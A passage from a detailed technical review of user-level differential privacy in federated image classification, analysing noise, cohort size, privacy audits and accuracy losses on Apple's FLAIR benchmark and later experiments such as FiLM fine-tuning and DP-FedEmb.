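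FLAIR's real population is already close to that limit. Raising the cohort from 1,000 to 5,000 users would shorten the noise from 11.8C to 11.6C, or about 2 per cent. Larger cohorts still help by averaging out the differences between users. With a population of a million, a larger cohort reduces the noise more, because z is near 1 and the simplification does not yet hold. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 users per round would shorten the noise from 0.71C to 0.57C.

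The other settings have larger effects. In the 41,131-user case:

- Stopping after 2,000 rounds would shorten the noise to 7.3C. Song and colleagues tried both 2,000 and 5,000 rounds when tuning.
- A budget of ε = 1 would lengthen it to about 22C, and ε = 8 would shorten it to about 3.5C.
- Training only 17,000 weights would cut it to 0.45C, though a shorter noise vector does not by itself make a better model.

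The noise length is also proportional to the clipping norm C.

The amount of noise added to each weight is the same in a model with a thousand weights as in one with eleven million. Because every weight receives noise, the total length of the noise vector grows with the square root of d, while the cap on the update's total length stays at C.

### Simulating a large cohort with a small one

Training with 5,000 simulated users per round for 5,000 rounds means 25 million rounds of local training. Song and colleagues used 200 users per round instead, a twenty-fifth of the work, and shrank the noise multiplier in the same proportion:

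z_small = (200 / 5,000) · z_large.

Multiplying z_large = 17.3 by 200/5,000 gives 0.69. Dividing by 200 users then gives the same noise per weight that a 5,000-user run would have. The simulated run does not itself satisfy ε = 2, but it estimates the accuracy of a larger run that would.

The estimate is good if 200 users give nearly the same average update as 5,000 would. The Reddit comparison of 100 and 1,250 users passed this test for text. Granqvist and colleagues repeated the test on images by training a small network on CIFAR-10. They compared training with larger cohorts to training with a fixed cohort and proportionally less noise. Accuracies under the two methods had a correlation close to 1, as did signal-to-noise ratios. They add that the small cohort must give a good signal when there is no noise, and that a real deployment must be able to gather the large cohort.

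The first condition holds less well for FLAIR's rare classes. Photos of *religion* come from 1.4 per cent of users, so a cohort of 200 contains about three such users on average, and some rounds have none. A cohort of 5,000 would contain about 70. The small cohort gives the same signal on average, but that signal varies much more from round to round, so the simulation may understate how well a private model could learn such a class.

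Simulations can also assume a larger population, which is a separate and much bigger step. Granqvist and colleagues set the population to a million for all their private benchmarks, whatever the size of the dataset. Their CIFAR-10 task has 1,000 artificial users, and they simulate the noise of a cohort containing all 1,000. Its ε = 2 therefore applies to a hypothetical service with a thousand times as many people. They argue that the assumption is reasonable for anyone who expects to have a million devices, and I agree. For FLAIR, it cuts the noise by a factor of about 16, so scores under the actual and assumed populations are not comparable.

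### Noise that cancels between rounds

DP-FTRL, the algorithm behind Google's keyboard models, does not need random cohorts because its noise is correlated across rounds. The model at any point is built from the sum of all updates so far, so the noise added in one round is meant to cancel part of the noise from earlier rounds.

The simplest version uses a tree. The server keeps noisy totals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 4,096 rounds, and can get the total of the updates up to any round by adding at most 12 of these blocks. If each person takes part once in 5,000 rounds, their update falls into 13 blocks, so the noise on each block has to be √13 times as large as it would be for a single round. The noise in the running total is then at most √(12 × 13), or about 12.5, times the single-round noise. With independent noise and no secret sampling, it would reach 71 times the single-round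 noise by the end.

Matrix factorisation generalises the tree by choosing the pattern of cancellation through numerical optimisation. In the banded version, each update affects the calculation for only a fixed number of rounds, so two contributions from one person do not overlap if they are at least that far apart. The guarantee then rests on a minimum gap between a person's turns, which the system can enforce, and doesn't need a secret lottery. (It is possible to combine the two.)

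Granqvist and colleagues set the gap between a phone's turns to 48 rounds. At 30 minutes per round, this means at most one turn a day. They call this a conservative guess and did not take it from any deployed system. Over 5,000 rounds, a phone could take part at most 105 times.

In tests at ε = 2, banded noise lowered the perplexity (a measure of error) of a StackOverflow next-word model from 69.1 to 62.5. On FLAIR, starting from a pretrained model, it raised average precision by only 0.15 points, about as much as results varied between repeated runs. Both figures assume a population of a million users. At that size, independent noise with random cohorts is already low on FLAIR, so banded noise has little left to cancel.

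### The limit on attacks at ε = 2

The noise buys a ceiling on how well anyone can tell whether a particular person took part. At a false alarm rate α, detection can't exceed e^ε · α + δ, which is where the 7.4 per cent at 1 per cent false alarms comes from. This is the limit for every procedure that satisfies (2, δ), including the worst one imaginable. Federated training with Gaussian noise is not the worst one. The central-limit method gives its limit directly as Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ), and with μ = 0.497 it is much lower:

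| False alarms | Most any (2, δ) procedure allows | Central-limit estimate for the FLAIR example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 1% | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 74% | 22% |

Both columns hold for an attacker who knows everything about the training except whether this one person's data was used. The right-hand column is approximate, but the error is unlikely to change the conclusion at these false alarm rates.

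### Attacks on fine-tuned classifiers

In *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023) measured how well a strong attack can tell whether a picture was in a model's training data. They took classifiers pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned them to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, using a few pictures per class. The attacker trained 256 "shadow" models on similar data, some with the picture and some without, and judged which group's outputs for that picture were more like the target model's. The attacker saw only the target model's outputs but knew the training method and its settings.

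Without differential privacy, the attack identified 82.2 per cent of the training pictures at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent when only the final layer was trained, with ten pictures per class. Using more pictures per class reduced the risk. A second configuration, which also adjusted a small set of scaling weights inside the network, was less vulnerable throughout. With that configuration, ten pictures per class and ε = 2, the attack identified 2.5 per cent of the training pictures at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 0.3 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

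The 82.2 and 2.5 per cent figures are not directly comparable because they come from different configurations and false alarm rates. The fall is still large, since the private model exposed only 0.3 per cent of its pictures at the stricter rate. At 1 per cent false alarms, the formal limit on the attack's success was 7.5 per cent, about three times the 2.5 per cent it achieved. That limit includes a δ of 1 in 1,000, which is too large by the usual standard for a training set of only 1,000 pictures.

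These experiments protect single pictures in a dataset held in one place. An attack on a federated model would target all of a person's photos, perhaps hundreds. Without noise, it could combine weak evidence from each photo, so user-level risk may be higher than these figures.

### Audits of user-level privacy

An audit runs an attack in order to check a stated guarantee. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If an attack detects a share TPR of participants with a false alarm rate FPR, then

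ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The attack on the classifier fine-tuned without privacy gives a lower bound of 6.7 on ε. The attack on the one fine-tuned at ε = 2 gives a lower bound of only 0.9, which is consistent with the guarantee. Both bounds ignore sampling error, which a proper audit has to subtract. *Canaries in the Bank* applies the method to whole users, but in a system that generates synthetic data rather than a federated classifier.

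The obvious way to audit federated training is to train many models with a test user and many without, but this takes a lot of computation and gives only a weak lower bound on ε. With 100 runs of each kind, even an attacker who was right every time could show only that ε was at least 3.5, at 95 per cent confidence for each error rate. A realistic attacker could show much less. An audit of that size therefore could not detect a violation in a system with a claimed ε of 4 and a true ε of 10.

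Two methods designed for federated learning can estimate ε from a single training run. *CANIFE* (2022) simulates a rogue client that follows the protocol but chooses its own data. In a given round, the method uses the current model and some public data to design a "canary", an example meant to be as detectable as possible, and then looks for it in the noisy aggregated update. From this it estimates ε for the round and compounds the estimate over the run.

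*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) adds artificial clients, called canaries, that take part in training as real clients do but send a random direction scaled to the full clipping norm. After training, the auditor measures how closely the final model's weights align with each canary's direction. Random directions in millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so consistent alignment is evidence that the canaries' updates affected the model. In a test on the Gaussian mechanism alone, with ten million dimensions and about 3,200 canaries, the method estimated ε as 1.00, 3.00 and 10.0 when the true values were 1, 3 and 10, with standard deviations of 0.1 or less. With only 10,000 dimensions, the estimate for ε = 1 had a standard deviation of 0.41. The method therefore suits models as large as the one in FLAIR.

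That test covers a single release of noise, not 5,000 rounds of training. An auditor who sees only the final model also tends to detect less leakage than one who watches every round, while the formal guarantee covers both. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) audits the whole training run by summing each canary's trace and fitting a bell curve to the totals. It covers both correlated and independent noise, and it reports a clear improvement over the alignment method.

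## The FLAIR experiment, with random and ImageNet starts

Song and colleagues used Apple's FLAIR benchmark to measure the accuracy lost to privacy. They trained one type of network on pooled photos, with federated learning, and with federated learning plus user-level differential privacy, each from random weights and from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining reduced the loss in overall AP from differential privacy by more than half, but the loss in per-class AP by only about an eighth.

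The paper's July 2022 preprint gives one figure for each setting. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year gives the mean of five runs with different random seeds. The figures below are five-run means unless marked otherwise.

### Photos grouped by photographer

FLAIR contains 429,078 photos from 51,414 Flickr users, and each photo keeps the ID of the user who posted it. Most earlier image benchmarks divided a standard dataset such as CIFAR-10 among simulated users. Those with real users could have too few for private training. For example, one dataset of landmark photos has 164,172 images but only 1,262 users, so it would need about 30 times as much noise as FLAIR's training users do at the same privacy budget.

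The photos are spread very unevenly. Most users have between one and ten, while the most active 2.3 per cent have as many as everyone else combined. Users also photograph different subjects with different cameras. To measure one part of this, Song and colleagues took only photos of *structure*, the most common label, and compared the pixel values in each user's photos with the average over all users. They then dealt the same photos at random to simulated users with the real mix of collection sizes. The real users differed from the average only slightly more than the simulated ones, so most of this difference came from small collections. (Pixel values capture things like brightness and colour, and not what the photos are about.)

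After photos with faces or other identifying details were filtered out, annotators labelled the main objects in the rest. They chose from 1,628 fine labels, each belonging to one of 17 coarse labels. The dataset's online description, Apple's *Federated Learning Annotated Image Repository (FLAIR)*, gives the example of a photo with the fine labels *bag*, *document*, *furniture*, *material* and *printed page*, and the coarse labels *equipment*, *material* and *structure*. The coarse labels are highly imbalanced, with *structure* occurring 228,923 times and *religion* 866 times.

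Apple splits the data by user, so test scores measure how well a model works for people whose photos were not used in training. The training set has 41,131 users with 345,879 photos, the validation set has 5,141 users with 39,239 photos, and the test set has 5,142 users with 43,960 photos.

### Two starts, three kinds of training

Every run used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network with about 11 million weights. For the pretrained start, Song and colleagues downloaded a standard copy trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with one that scores FLAIR's labels.

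The two starts also used different normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to keep training stable. ResNet-18 normally uses batch normalisation, which stores running averages computed from the training images. In federated learning those averages would come from users' photos, and sharing them with the server would reveal information about the photos. For the random start, Song and colleagues switched to group normalisation, which works on each image separately and stores no averages. For the pretrained start they kept batch normalisation, froze the averages from ImageNet, and trained only the scale and bias numbers in those layers.

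| | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Group | Batch, with frozen averages |
| Centralised training | 100 passes, learning rate 0.0005 | 50 passes, learning rate 0.0001 |
| Learning rate on the device | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Server learning rate without privacy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Server learning rate with privacy | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Federated training ran for 5,000 rounds with 200 users in each. Each chosen user's device made two passes over at most 512 of its photos, in batches of 16. The server fed the average update to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Each user was chosen about 24 times on average, so the model trained on a typical user's photos about 49 times.

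Song and colleagues set a target of ε = 2 and δ = N^(−1.1) for the private runs, where N is the number of training users, and used the noise per weight of a 5,000-user cohort. Adaptive clipping followed the 0.1 quantile of update norms, so devices shortened about nine updates in ten. The supplement to the published paper, *Datasheets for FLAIR Dataset*, lists the settings they searched, which included only one other quantile, 0.2. They chose the settings that scored best on the validation users. The stated ε does not include the privacy loss from this search.

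### Scores on the 17 coarse labels

In this table, the brackets hold the preprint's single run.

| | Per-class AP, random start | Per-class AP, ImageNet start | Overall AP, random start | Overall AP, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 60.6 (60.40) | 67.8 (67.71) | 87.4 (87.61) | 90.5 (90.40) |
| Federated | 50.1 (50.41) | 62.0 (62.09) | 82.8 (82.87) | 89.0 (88.77) |
| Private federated | 29.2 (28.80) | 43.8 (44.28) | 63.6 (63.19) | 80.2 (80.20) |
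| Privacy cost, points | 20.9 (21.6) | 18.2 (17.8) | 19.2 (19.7) | 8.8 (8.6) |
| Privacy cost, per cent | 42 (43) | 29 (29) | 23 (24) | 10 (10) |

ImageNet pretraining improved accuracy in every setting, with the smallest gains in centralised training and the largest in private federated training. It raised per-class AP by 7.2 points in centralised training, 11.9 in federated training and 14.6 in private federated training, and overall AP by 3.1, 6.2 and 16.6 points respectively. It also roughly halved the loss in per-class AP from moving from centralised to non-private federated training, from 10.5 points with random starting weights to 5.8 with ImageNet weights.

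Even with an ImageNet start, the private model scored 6.3 points lower on per-class AP and 2.6 points lower on overall AP than the non-private federated model that started from random weights.

The private models' errors were mostly missed objects. Song and colleagues turned the models' scores into yes-or-no predictions and measured precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true labels that the model finds). From the ImageNet start, privacy lowered overall precision from 82.8 to 77.8 per cent and overall recall from 77.2 to 63.8 per cent. From random weights, it lowered recall from 67.7 to 45.7 per cent, so the private model missed more than half of the true labels.

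### Points against per cent

Song and colleagues report the drop in accuracy from privacy only in relative terms. From random weights, they put it at about 40 per cent in the per-class scores and 24 per cent in the overall scores. From ImageNet weights, the drops are about 30 and 10 per cent. By this relative measure, pretraining helps both scores a good deal.

In the preprint, ImageNet pretraining reduced the drop in overall AP under differential privacy from 19.7 to 8.6 points, but reduced the drop in per-class AP only from 21.6 to 17.8. The five-run means show reductions of 10.4 points for overall AP and 2.7 for per-class AP.

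Pretraining reduces the relative loss in per-class AP from 42 to 29 per cent, mostly because it raises the baseline from 50.1 to 62.0. If the pretrained model had lost the same 20.9 points as the model trained from random weights, its loss would have been 34 per cent. The smaller loss in points accounts for the remaining fall to 29 per cent. For overall AP, the higher baseline alone would have reduced the loss only from 23 to 22 per cent, and the smaller loss in points accounts for the rest of the fall to 10 per cent.

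The scores can also be compared by how far they fall short of a perfect 100. Privacy increased the per-class shortfall by 42 per cent with random starting weights (from 49.9 to 70.8) and by 48 per cent with ImageNet weights (from 38.0 to 56.2), so by this measure pretraining didn't reduce the per-class effect of privacy. The overall shortfall grew by a factor of 2.1 with random weights and 1.8 with ImageNet weights, so pretraining's advantage there looks smaller than it does in points.

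The pretrained model's final private score is about 15 points higher on either average, and this is the relevant comparison when deciding whether to use a pretrained model. Whether pretraining makes a classifier less sensitive to noise should be judged by the drop in score under private training, and the answer depends on how the average weights the classes.

### The common classes gain and the rare ones don't

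The scores for single classes show where the difference between the two averages comes from.

| Class | Random start, without → with privacy | Points lost | ImageNet start, without → with privacy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Structure* | 86.9 → 65.6 | 21.3 (25%) | 91.5 → 84.0 | 7.5 (8%) |
| *Animal* | 74.3 → 25.4 | 48.9 (66%) | 91.3 → 77.1 | 14.2 (16%) |
| *Games* | 3.6 → 0.3 | 3.3 (92%) | 24.7 → 0.4 | 24.3 (98%) |
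| *Religion* | 5.3 → 0.2 | 5.1 (96%) | 9.8 → 0.5 | 9.3 (95%) |

With random starting weights, privacy lowered AP more for *animal* than for any other class, and pretraining cut that loss by more than two thirds. For *games*, pretraining made the loss about seven times as large in points. Without privacy, pretraining raised the AP for *games* from 3.6 to 24.7. With privacy, the pretrained model scored 0.4, hardly better than the private model trained from random weights, so the noise removed nearly all of the gain from pretraining.

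The same pattern appears when all 17 classes are grouped by frequency. The eight most common run from *structure* to *liquid*. The next four are *art*, *interior room*, *light* and *recreation*, and the rarest five are *celebration*, *fire*, *music*, *games* and *religion*. The table gives the mean AP for each group.

| Classes | Random start, without → with privacy | Points lost | ImageNet start, without → with privacy | Points lost |
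|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight most common | 81.6 → 56.9 | 24.7 (30%) | 88.9 → 78.3 | 10.6 (12%) |
| Next four | 31.6 → 8.9 | 22.8 (72%) | 46.3 → 24.7 | 21.5 (47%) |
| Rarest five | 14.3 → 1.4 | 12.9 (90%) | 31.5 → 3.9 | 27.6 (88%) |

Pretraining more than halved the AP lost to differential privacy for the common classes, left it about the same for the middle group, and doubled it in points for the five rarest classes. Per-class AP averages these opposite changes, so the loss on that metric shrank by only a few points. The loss in overall AP shrank a lot because overall AP depends mostly on the common classes.

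Starting from random weights, the rare classes lost fewer points only because their scores were already low without privacy. They lost about nine tenths of their score from either start. A class's score does not depend only on its rarity, though. Without privacy, the pretrained model scored 65.6 on *fire*, one of the rarest classes, and only 37.2 on *light*, which is more common, presumably because fire is easy to recognise. With privacy, the score on *fire* dropped to 13.0, the largest loss in points of any class from either start.

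Song and colleagues also computed a score for each test user and found that private training lowered it for almost all of them, not only those with unusual photos.

### Why noise hurts rare classes more

Song and colleagues point to the sparse signal. Few users have photos of a rare class, so few updates in a round contain information about it, and the noise hides it. By a rough calculation, with 5,000 users per round, the noise in the average update has a standard deviation of about 0.0035C along any one direction. In FLAIR, 87 per cent of users have photos labelled *structure*, and together they could move the average by up to 0.87C. Only 1.4 per cent have photos labelled *religion*, and they could move it by at most 0.014C, even if their whole updates were about religion. Most of these users probably have other photos too, which would make the movement smaller.

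Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, proved a theoretical result consistent with this. They analysed a small network that learns to tell two classes apart, where each class has a common and a rare group of examples and each group has its own visual feature. Their upper and lower limits on the error after private training both contain a term for the privacy noise that is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. The term also grows when the group's feature is weak compared with the noise, so unusual examples of a common class lose accuracy too.

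*Structure* is about 264 times as common as *religion* in FLAIR, but this does not imply 264 times the damage. Xu and Chen's proof covers a two-layer network and privacy for single records, and it bounds the training loss function on new data, not average precision. It supports the direction of the FLAIR result more than its size.

Earlier experiments had found an effect in the same direction. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that private training reduced accuracy more on underrepresented species in a collection of wildlife photos, and on darker-skinned faces when models classified age and gender. Classes on which a model was already inaccurate tended to lose the most accuracy.

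*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), however, reports that on two datasets, Adult and Dutch, the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy. In one comparison, men lost more accuracy than women, although the model without privacy was less accurate for women. This is weak evidence against the FLAIR pattern, because those tests compared two groups of people, whereas FLAIR's classes differ in frequency by a factor of hundreds.

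### What remains when there is only one class

Song and colleagues also trained models to predict only whether a photo contains *structure*. About half of the photos have this label, so rare classes can't affect the result. Privacy lowered AP by 17.2 points (from 84.5 to 67.3) when training started from random weights, and by 6.4 points (from 90.5 to 84.1) when it started from ImageNet weights.

Guessing would score about 53, roughly the percentage of photos with the label. The model trained from random weights therefore lost more than half of its lead over guessing, while the pretrained model lost about a sixth. This is the benchmark's clearest evidence that pretraining can greatly reduce the accuracy lost to privacy. It also shows that training from random weights loses a lot of accuracy under this privacy budget, even when every user has plenty of useful training data.

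### The failure on 1,628 fine labels

The fine labels were too hard for federated training, with or without privacy.

| | Per-class AP, random start | Per-class AP, ImageNet start | Overall AP, random start | Overall AP, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 14.6 | 20.0 | 42.8 | 48.0 |
| Federated | 1.5 | 2.0 | 22.5 | 27.0 |
| Private federated | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Per-class AP fell by about 90 per cent when Song and colleagues moved from centralised to federated training, before they added any noise. Adding privacy lowered it by a further 1.2 points from random weights and 1.5 from ImageNet weights. These drops are small because there was little AP left to lose, so they don't show that privacy has little effect on accuracy in this task.

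Overall AP was higher without privacy, so it could fall further. Privacy lowered it by 15.4 points from random weights and 14.7 from ImageNet weights, so pretraining made almost no difference to the size of the drop in points. The private models did even worse on yes-or-no predictions. The one that started from random weights had zero precision and recall, and the pretrained one found 0.2 per cent of the true labels.

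Of the 1,628 fine classes, 1,255 appear in the photos of fewer than one user in a thousand, or at most 51 people in the whole dataset. With 200 users per round, such a class appears in about one round in five at most. There are also 134 classes with fewer than 20 training examples, and 11 classes in the validation and test photos that never occur in training (the counts overlap). Centralised training does better, but its best per-class AP is still only 20.0.

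### Larger cohorts

Song and colleagues also varied the cohort size and tracked per-class AP on the validation users across rounds. Models trained with larger cohorts learned faster and reached higher AP from both random and ImageNet starts. The researchers attribute this to the lower noise and conclude that a network as large as ResNet-18 needs thousands of users per round.

The benefit of larger cohorts should level off above 1,000 users per round, where the central-limit estimate of the noise barely falls. The estimated noise length is about 15.8C with 200 users and 11.8C with 1,000, though the estimate is rough for small cohorts and tends to understate their noise.

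### How sound the comparison is

Chance differences between runs don't explain the main result. The preprint reported only single runs, but the published version reported five, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points for every AP score on the coarse labels. The 2.7-point narrowing in per-class AP therefore has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Granqvist and colleagues later repeated the non-private federated run from ImageNet weights in three software frameworks and got between 61.1 and 62.2, which supports the original 62.0.

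The scores for rare classes are much less stable. In the preprint's single run, the pretrained federated model scored 17.0 on *games* and 18.3 on *recreation*, compared with five-run means of 24.7 and 29.0. The test set probably contains only about 90 *religion* photos. The broad pattern is the same in both versions, but a difference of a few points on one rare class may be noise.

A harder problem is that the two networks also use different normalisation layers, group normalisation for the random start and frozen batch normalisation for the ImageNet start. Song and colleagues did not train a pretrained network with group normalisation, so their results can't separate the effect of the ImageNet weights from the effect of the layers. Within each start, the private and non-private runs use the same layers, so the accuracy loss from privacy is a fair measurement for that network. But the different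 layers could have widened or narrowed the gap between the two accuracy losses.

The different learning rates worry me less than the layers might suggest at first. A randomly initialized network needs larger steps than one that starts close to a good solution, so a shared rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

However, Song and colleagues searched a narrow range of settings, and several of the chosen values lie at its edge, including the 5,000 rounds, the clipping quantile of 0.1 and the non-private server learning rate of 0.1. Better values may lie outside that range, and they could change the private and non-private scores by different amounts.

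The accuracy loss from privacy also combines the effects of clipping and noise. The private runs clipped (shortened) about 90 per cent of the updates and then added noise, while the non-private runs did neither. Song and colleagues did not report a run with clipping but no noise, which would show how much of the loss comes from each. The separation matters for rare classes because clipping may affect users with unusual photos most.

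All the scores come from one architecture with all its weights trained. The private pretrained model reached 44 points on per-class AP, but higher scores are possible at ε = 2, since Tobaben and colleagues later reached 51.9 with a pretrained ResNet-18 by training only about 17,000 of its weights.

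## Later experiments with other models and assumptions

Song and colleagues measured the accuracy lost to user-level differential privacy for one network, with every weight trained, and 41,131 users. In later experiments that changed these conditions, the loss was almost zero on one benchmark, but on others the private model did no better than guessing.

### Training a few thousand weights

Tobaben and colleagues kept FLAIR's privacy budget, cohort, number of rounds and clipping rule, but froze most of the network. In one version the devices trained only the last layer, which turns the network's features into scores for the 17 coarse labels. In another they also trained FiLM layers, which multiply each internal signal by one number and add another. The normalisation layers already contain these numbers, so FiLM adds no parameters to the network.

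ResNet-18 has 7,808 such numbers, and the last layer has about 8,700 weights. Each device therefore sends about 17,000 numbers per round instead of 11.2 million. At four bytes per number, the upload shrinks from about 45 MB to less than 70 kB.

The table gives scores at ε = 2 for ResNet-18 and two larger networks. The counts for the last layer and FiLM are approximate.

| Network and trained part | Weights trained | Per-class AP, without → with privacy | Points lost | Overall AP, without → with privacy | Points lost |
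|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all | 11.2 million | 62.1 → 44.3 | 17.8 (29%) | 88.8 → 80.2 | 8.6 |
| ResNet-18, FiLM and last layer | 17,000 | 59.7 → 51.9 | 7.8 (13%) | 87.7 → 85.2 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-18, last layer | 8,700 | 57.9 → 47.2 | 10.7 (18%) | 85.8 → 83.4 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50, all | 23.5 million | 72.3 → 52.3 | 20.0 (28%) | 91.9 → 86.6 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50, FiLM and last layer | 46,000 | 70.2 → 51.3 | 18.9 (27%) | 90.6 → 84.2 | 6.4 |
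| ResNet-50, last layer | 35,000 | 60.5 → 50.4 | 10.1 (17%) | 86.7 → 83.8 | 2.9 |
| ViT-B, all | 85.8 million | 72.9 → 49.7 | 23.2 (32%) | 93.1 → 86.1 | 7.0 |
| ViT-B, FiLM and last layer | 51,000 | 74.7 → 57.2 | 17.5 (23%) | 92.7 → 89.2 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B, last layer | 13,000 | 70.0 → 59.0 | 11.0 (16%) | 87.6 → 85.9 | 1.7 |

On ResNet-18, training every weight gave the highest per-class AP of the three methods without differential privacy but the lowest with it, below even training only the last layer, which cannot adapt the network's features to Flickr photos. FiLM scored 2.4 points lower than full training without noise and 7.6 points higher with noise.

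Relative to the clipping norm, the whole noise vector is about 26 times shorter with 17,000 weights than with 11.2 million.

The comparison between FiLM and full training on ResNet-18 was not made under identical conditions. Tobaben and colleagues took the full-training scores from the FLAIR preprint and ran only the other versions themselves. Their ResNet-18 used group normalisation, according to their list of trained layers, while the pretrained network in the FLAIR paper used frozen batch normalisation. Every score comes from a single run, because one run took between 18 and 75 GPU hours. Still, the 7.6-point gain is far larger than the typical variation of 0.5 points between Song and colleagues' repeated runs.

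### Larger networks

ResNet-50 is a deeper version of ResNet-18, and ViT-B is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. When the devices trained all the weights, privacy reduced per-class AP more in larger networks, by 17.8 points for ResNet-18, 20.0 for ResNet-50 and 23.2 for ViT-B. Both larger networks still scored higher than ResNet-18 with privacy. ViT-B finished 5.4 points ahead of ResNet-18, even though it has almost eight times as many weights, all of them noisy in this setting.

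So the number of noisy weights can't be the whole explanation. ResNet-50 is further evidence, since training all 23.5 million weights did slightly better under privacy than training 46,000 of them, though the gap is one point from single runs and may be chance. The two larger networks also had better public pretraining, on ImageNet-21K, which is much bigger than the standard 1,000-class ImageNet used for ResNet-18. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of network size from that of pretraining data.

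Tobaben and colleagues summarise the ViT-B result as 59% accuracy with privacy and 74.7% without. As the table shows, this 15.7-point gap compares the best private model, which trains only the last layer, with the best non-private model, which uses FiLM. When the method is the same on both sides, privacy lowers accuracy by 11.0 points for last-layer training and 17.5 points for FiLM.

They also write that training only the last layer gives the smallest relative drop, around 10 per cent. In their tables, this drop is 10 to 11 points of per-class AP, which is a relative drop of 16 to 18 per cent. On ResNet-18, the drop was smaller with FiLM than with last-layer training.

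The best private model also depends on how AP is averaged. ViT-B with only its last layer trained had the highest per-class AP, but ViT-B with FiLM had the highest overall AP, at 89.2. That is about the same as the non-private ResNet-18, so on overall AP, using a better public model made up for the loss that noise caused in the smaller one. On per-class AP, the best private score was still 3.1 points below the non-private ResNet-18. Rare labels remained a problem. Averaged over the classes, the best private ViT-B found only 39.8 per cent of the true labels, compared with 52.0 per cent for the same version without privacy.

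### The same network with a million assumed users

The benchmark that Granqvist and colleagues published with Apple's simulation library also uses FLAIR's coarse labels, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and ε = 2, with all 11.2 million weights trainable. Its private model reached a per-class AP of 61.5. The non-private runs scored 61.8 with one version of the library and 61.1 with the next, so the earlier gap of about 18 points between private and non-private training did not appear.

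The most obvious change is the assumed population of a million users, which makes the noise about 16 times smaller than for the real 41,131. But several other settings also differ from those of Song and colleagues:

- The clipping norm was fixed at 0.1 for the whole run. Song and colleagues used adaptive clipping, aimed at the 0.1 quantile of update lengths. The two numbers are the same by coincidence and mean different things.
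- The server learning rate was 0.1 both with and without privacy. Song and colleagues lowered it to 0.02 for private training.
- The scores come from FLAIR's validation users, and not from its test users.
- The privacy accountant was a newer one, which needs slightly less noise, and δ was one in a million, which needs slightly more.

Some of these can be set aside. Validation and test users seem about equally hard, since the non-private score of 61.8 is very close to the 62.0 that Song and colleagues measured on test users. The choice of accountant and δ changes the noise by a modest fraction. The difference in learning rate may well result from the lower noise, because the server can safely take larger steps when the average it receives is less noisy.

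The clipping norm is harder to rule out as a cause of the recovery. The noise is proportional to the norm, so a fixed norm lower than adaptive clipping would have chosen reduces the noise further, while a higher one preserves more of each update. Granqvist and colleagues did not run their settings with the real population, which would have isolated the effect. The sixteenfold change in noise is still by far the largest difference between the two experiments and probably caused most of the recovery.

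With the noise this low, differences between users affected the score more than privacy did. Granqvist and colleagues also assigned FLAIR's photos at random to simulated users with 50 photos each. The private model then scored 65.2, which is 3.8 points higher than when the photos were grouped by their real photographers. Part of that gain may come from every user having the same number of photos.

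Two variants of federated averaging that discourage devices from drifting far from the shared model scored within 0.1 points of the ordinary version. But SCAFFOLD, a popular method that sends extra correction terms along with the updates, scored only 51.6.

A large assumed population also helps models without pretraining. On CIFAR-10, with images randomly assigned to 1,000 artificial users, a small network trained from scratch reached 70.4 per cent accuracy without privacy and 68.8 per cent at ε = 2. This loss of 1.6 points is far smaller than the 20 points that the randomly initialized model lost on FLAIR, though the task and the measure are different.

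### Faces, landmarks and species

In *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xu, Collins and colleagues (2022) studied a task that can get harder as users are added. An embedding model turns a photo into a list of numbers, in this case 128, so that two photos of the same person get similar lists. Such a model is usually trained by adding a last layer with 128 weights for every person in the training data and having the network pick the right person. With ten million people, this layer has 1.28 billion weights, about 54 times as many as the ResNet-50 underneath it. Ordinary private training would add noise to all of them.

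Their method, DP-FedEmb, never shares the last layer. In each round the server samples users and sorts them at random into groups called virtual clients, which had 32 people each in the main experiments. Each group receives the shared network and a new, randomly initialised last layer that covers only its own members. It trains both, with a much higher learning rate for the last layer, and then discards that layer. The server clips each group's change to the shared network, adds up the clipped changes and adds noise. The amount of noise therefore no longer grows with the number of people to recognise.

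DP-FedEmb has to group users because each person's photos usually show only one face, and a network can't learn to tell faces apart from one face. Forming the groups means putting several people's photos together in a data centre, so although DP-FedEmb gives user-level privacy with an algorithm taken from federated learning, it does not keep the photos on people's devices.

Grouping also complicates the privacy calculation. If one more person joins a group, the group's update can change direction, so the sum can change by twice the clipping norm. Xu and colleagues overlooked this in an early draft and corrected it by defining neighbouring datasets as ones in which one person's data is *replaced*, because swapping a member changes the sum by the same amount whether or not users are grouped. The conference version's abstract still states ε < 2, although the paper's table lists 3.90. The later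 version's abstract states ε < 4.

The main experiment used DigiFace, a set of computer-generated faces with 72 images of each of 9,047 people. The score is the share of same-person pairs the model recognises when the threshold allows one false match in a thousand. Training on pooled data without privacy reached 75.5 per cent on the test faces, and DP-FedEmb reached 72.4 per cent at ε = 3.90.

Adding noise lowered DP-FedEmb's score on the validation faces from 79.1 to 72.6 per cent, a drop of 6.5 points, or 8 per cent. Xu and colleagues describe the drop as less than 5 per cent, which is true relative to pooled training, but pooled training scored lower than DP-FedEmb without noise.

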